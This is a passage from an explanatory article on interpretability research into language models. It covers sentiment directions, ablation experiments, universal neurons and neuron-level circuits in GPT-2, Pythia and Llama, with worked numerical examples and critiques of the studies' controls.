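The template reviews in this test contained adjectives that the researchers had not used to find the directions. The treebank phrases are a harder test because people wrote them for real film reviews. DAS does best partly because it chooses a direction by its effect on the answers. When the researchers let it use two or three dimensions instead of one, its treebank score fell to 49.0% and then 39.4%, so the extra dimensions probably captured quirks of the template.

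The direction's value also depends on context. In "You never fail", the value at "fail" starts out negative and turns positive after a few layers of GPT-2. Across 27 examples of negation, the sign changed in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

There is less evidence on whether the direction responds to anything other than sentiment. The researchers sampled words from web pages across the direction's whole range of values and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment. In the top and bottom 0.1% of values, the direction matched GPT-4's judgment more than 90% of the time. Like checking a neuron's top pictures, this measures precision at the extremes but not the hit rate.

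### Deleting the direction

Deleting a direction removes one weighted sum from the stream and leaves everything at right angles to it in place. If *a* is the stream at one token, *d* the direction (with length 1) and μ the average of *a* · *d* over a dataset, mean ablation replaces *a* with

$$a'=a-(a\cdot d)\,d+\mu\,d$$

For example, let *d* be (0.6, 0.8), *a* be (3, 1) and the average μ be 0.6. Then *a* · *d* is 2.6, and *a*′ is (1.8, −0.6), whose component along *d* is 0.6. Both entries changed, although the operation adjusted only the component along *d*.

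Tigges and colleagues did this in every layer of Pythia 2.8B while it classified sentences from the treebank. They used only sentences that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%:

| Replaced with its average | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random direction, at every token | changed by less than 1 point |
| The sentiment direction, at every token | 62% |
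| The sentiment direction, at commas only | 82% |
| The whole stream, at commas only | 81% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy above chance. Its accuracy fell to 57% on 2,000 of the longer IMDB reviews, which it had also classified correctly.

Accuracy that starts at 100% can only go down, but deleting random directions does little harm, so deletion alone is not very damaging. Random directions are a lenient control, though, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction will be almost at right angles to anything the model uses. Deleting a direction that DAS had found for another concept, such as verb tense, would be a stricter test.

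The sentiment direction doesn't contain all the information the model uses, either. In the smallest GPT-2, Tigges and colleagues identified nine attention heads that handle the template reviews. Swapping only the part of these heads' activations that lies along the sentiment direction, at the adjective and verb, reversed 58.3% of the answers, while swapping the full activations there reversed 97%. The researchers also wondered whether they had found one direction used for all sentiment tasks or just the largest component shared by several directions, each used for a different task.

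The 38-point loss on the treebank isn't comparable with the tiny loss Donnelly and Roegiest found, because they removed the sentiment neuron only from a retrained probe. Tigges and colleagues changed the running model and removed the contributions of every neuron that writes along the direction, so duplicate neurons could not compensate. A fair comparison would require deleting the 2017 network's best sentiment direction while it runs.

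### Sentiment stored at commas

Ablating the sentiment direction at commas accounted for 18 of the 38 points lost, although a comma expresses no sentiment. The model apparently stores the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation after it and uses it later. Replacing the whole stream at the commas caused a drop only one point larger than replacing the sentiment direction there, so nearly everything the commas contribute to this task lies along that direction.

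Tigges and colleagues examined this with stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and the model has to choose "excited" or "nervous" to describe how one of them feels about an invitation. They swapped what the attention heads read at chosen words without changing where the heads attended. Swapping everything changed the gap between the two answers' scores by 75%. Swapping only the phrases before the commas changed it by 38%, and swapping only the commas and full stops by 37%.

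The punctuation mattered more when the question came later. Swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrases when no irrelevant text followed each character's preference, and 1.15 times the effect of swapping the phrases when 22 tokens of irrelevant text did.

OpenAI noticed something similar in 2017, when it found that the sentiment neuron's value often changed most at the end of a sentence. But an LSTM has to carry its estimate forward in its current state, while a transformer can store the estimate at a comma and retrieve it later through attention.

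### When one neuron is enough

MLP neurons may be more likely than entries of the residual stream to match concepts, because the model applies the activation function to each neuron separately. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested how many neurons a probe needs to detect a property of text. They trained probes for more than 100 such properties on seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and reduced the number of neurons available to each probe from 256 to one.

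One neuron was often enough to recognise the context of a passage, such as French text, US patents or code in the programming language Go. A neuron in Pythia 1B responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, many of which also use the word.

By contrast, many single neurons seemed to detect compound words such as "social security" almost perfectly in the probe's dataset, but in a wider collection of text they responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding up three of these neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Suppose, for example, that each of the three has the value 2 for "social security" and 3 for many other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is then 6 for "social security" and at most 3 for anything else, even though each neuron on its own responds more strongly to other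 phrases.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the difference in terms of superposition. The language of a passage helps predict nearly every word in it, so a dedicated neuron for it is useful. A particular phrase is rare, and two different two-word phrases can't end at the same token, so phrases can share neurons with little interference.

Even neurons with good scores needed checking. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.95. Yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw counts, and the rest were section headings. Several neurons for types of athlete responded to their sports in general, but the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada instead.

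The researchers set some of the context neurons to zero. Setting one neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. Other contexts were nearly unaffected, but this is expected because the neuron is almost inactive there. Setting random neurons to zero and measuring the error on French text would be a better control, especially for an effect as small as 0.2%.

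### How many neurons recur in other models

If a concept naturally belongs to a single neuron, separately trained models should develop similar neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that had started from different random weights. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and computed the correlation between each neuron in one copy and every neuron in the other four. For neuron *i*, they calculated

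$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij}-\max_j \bar\rho^{m}_{ij}\Big)$$

Here ρ is the correlation with neuron *j* in copy *m*, and ρ̄ is the correlation after randomly mixing that copy's neurons, which is roughly a rotation. Subtracting the second maximum shows how much better single neurons match than random directions do.

The researchers called a neuron universal if this difference was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia 160M. Size alone can't explain the variation in these shares, since Pythia 160M is closer in size to the small GPT-2 but has a share close to the medium one's.

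Many of the universal neurons had a clear role. Some responded to individual letters, covering 18 of the 26 in the alphabet, and others to a comma just before the current token, medical texts, or places in Japan. Many had near duplicates in the same model, which makes it harder to interpret the effect of deleting any one of them.

The function of some neurons is hard to see from the examples that activate them most. When Gurnee and colleagues clamped one neuron in the last layer at high values, the model became less certain of the next token, but its ranking of the candidates barely changed. For comparison, they also clamped 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The researchers caution that the experiment doesn't prove the model normally uses the neuron to express uncertainty, and in some cases a higher activation made the model more certain.

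A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked such neurons during the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and more than 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Deleting them significantly raised the models' error and changed their predictions, with the largest effects in the first layer. This shows that the models use these neurons as a group. To show that they matter more than other neurons, one would have to find that deleting them does more damage than deleting equally large random groups from the same layers.

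A neuron that does not recur in another model may still have a clear meaning. If one model has a neuron for French and another has separate neurons for French nouns and French verbs, their correlations could fall below the threshold even though all three neurons are easy to interpret.

### Tracing a task through neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for a task, regardless of what each neuron represents. They had Llama 3.1 8B choose between verb forms, such as "like" rather than "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They scored every neuron's influence on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, selected the highest-scoring neurons as a "circuit", and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

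Let *m* be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. The test compares the intact model *M* with three altered versions: one in which only the circuit *C* works normally, one in which everything except the circuit does, and one in which nothing does (∅). The researchers set the remaining neurons to their averages and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

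A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If *m* is 4 for the intact model, 0 with nothing working, 3.8 with only the circuit working and 0.2 without the circuit, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

A circuit of about 200 neurons, out of hundreds of thousands, scored close to perfect on both measures. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features needed about the same number of features. Results were broadly similar for two Gemma 2 models.

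The result depends on which values represent the neurons and how their influence is scored. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's outputs, which sum the neurons' contributions. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, a common scoring method that averages a neuron's influence over several steps between two activations, neurons still did somewhat worse than autoencoder entries. The gap closed with RelP, a method that approximates the model's nonlinear parts with linear ones.

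The main comparison is between kinds of unit and has no control with random neurons. This matters little for the verb task, where 200 random neurons would presumably achieve almost nothing. RelP was compared with a random control on a separate benchmark, which uses whole attention heads and MLP layers. Its circuits had an average error of 0.08 on that benchmark, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

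### Why a few neurons can do the work without one concept each

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful, and sorted those neurons into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

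Individual neurons did not always fit the name of their group. According to the descriptions, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

Such neurons can still produce the right answer together, because the model adds up their effects. Suppose a Texas neuron adds 2 points each to the scores of Austin, Dallas and Houston, and a capitals neuron adds 2 points each to Austin, Sacramento and Albany. Austin gets 4 points and every other city gets 2, so the model answers "Austin" although neither neuron stands for Austin. Without the Texas neuron, Austin would tie with the other two capitals.

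One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. In a majority of 50 questions about different cities, multiplying its activation by factors from 0 to 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The researchers had chosen the neuron for its high influence score, so the result is only weak evidence of how common such neurons are. Repeating the test on random neurons from the same layer would show how unusual it is.

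### Are neurons the wrong unit of analysis?

Gurnee and colleagues concluded from their low recurrence figures that individual neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours". The compound-word neurons support this view, since nobody could guess from their responses alone that they help detect "social security". The experiment on grammatical words described earlier also supports it, since deleting one neuron hardly mattered but deleting the corresponding direction did.

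The sentiment direction is weaker evidence than it seems that a concept is spread across many neurons. The direction involves many entries of the residual stream, but those entries aren't neurons, and a few MLP neurons could still account for most of what the model writes along it. Tigges and colleagues found that a few GPT-2 neurons have output weights unusually well aligned with the direction. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, and another to words like "however" after something negative. They call these examples anecdotal and didn't report deleting the neurons.

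Arora and colleagues argue that researchers who compared autoencoders with MLP outputs gave up on neurons too soon. They recommend learning as much as possible from neurons before turning to learned features. Neurons need no extra training and, unlike autoencoders, leave no unexplained remainder.

A critic can reply that 200 neurons are a lot to understand for a task as simple as choosing between two verb forms. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their account of the Dallas question is readable partly because they selected 23 of the 257 neurons for their clear descriptions. An autoencoder circuit of the same size might be easier to read if its features had clearer meanings, but that advantage is uncertain because partly random autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones in the tests.

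Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Comparisons across models test whether the same neurons recur, and they show that training usually doesn't reliably give a concept its own neuron. Circuit size is a measure of how few neurons a task depends on, which is a few hundred for the verb task. Neurons can therefore be good units for tracing a computation even when most of them don't match a single concept well.
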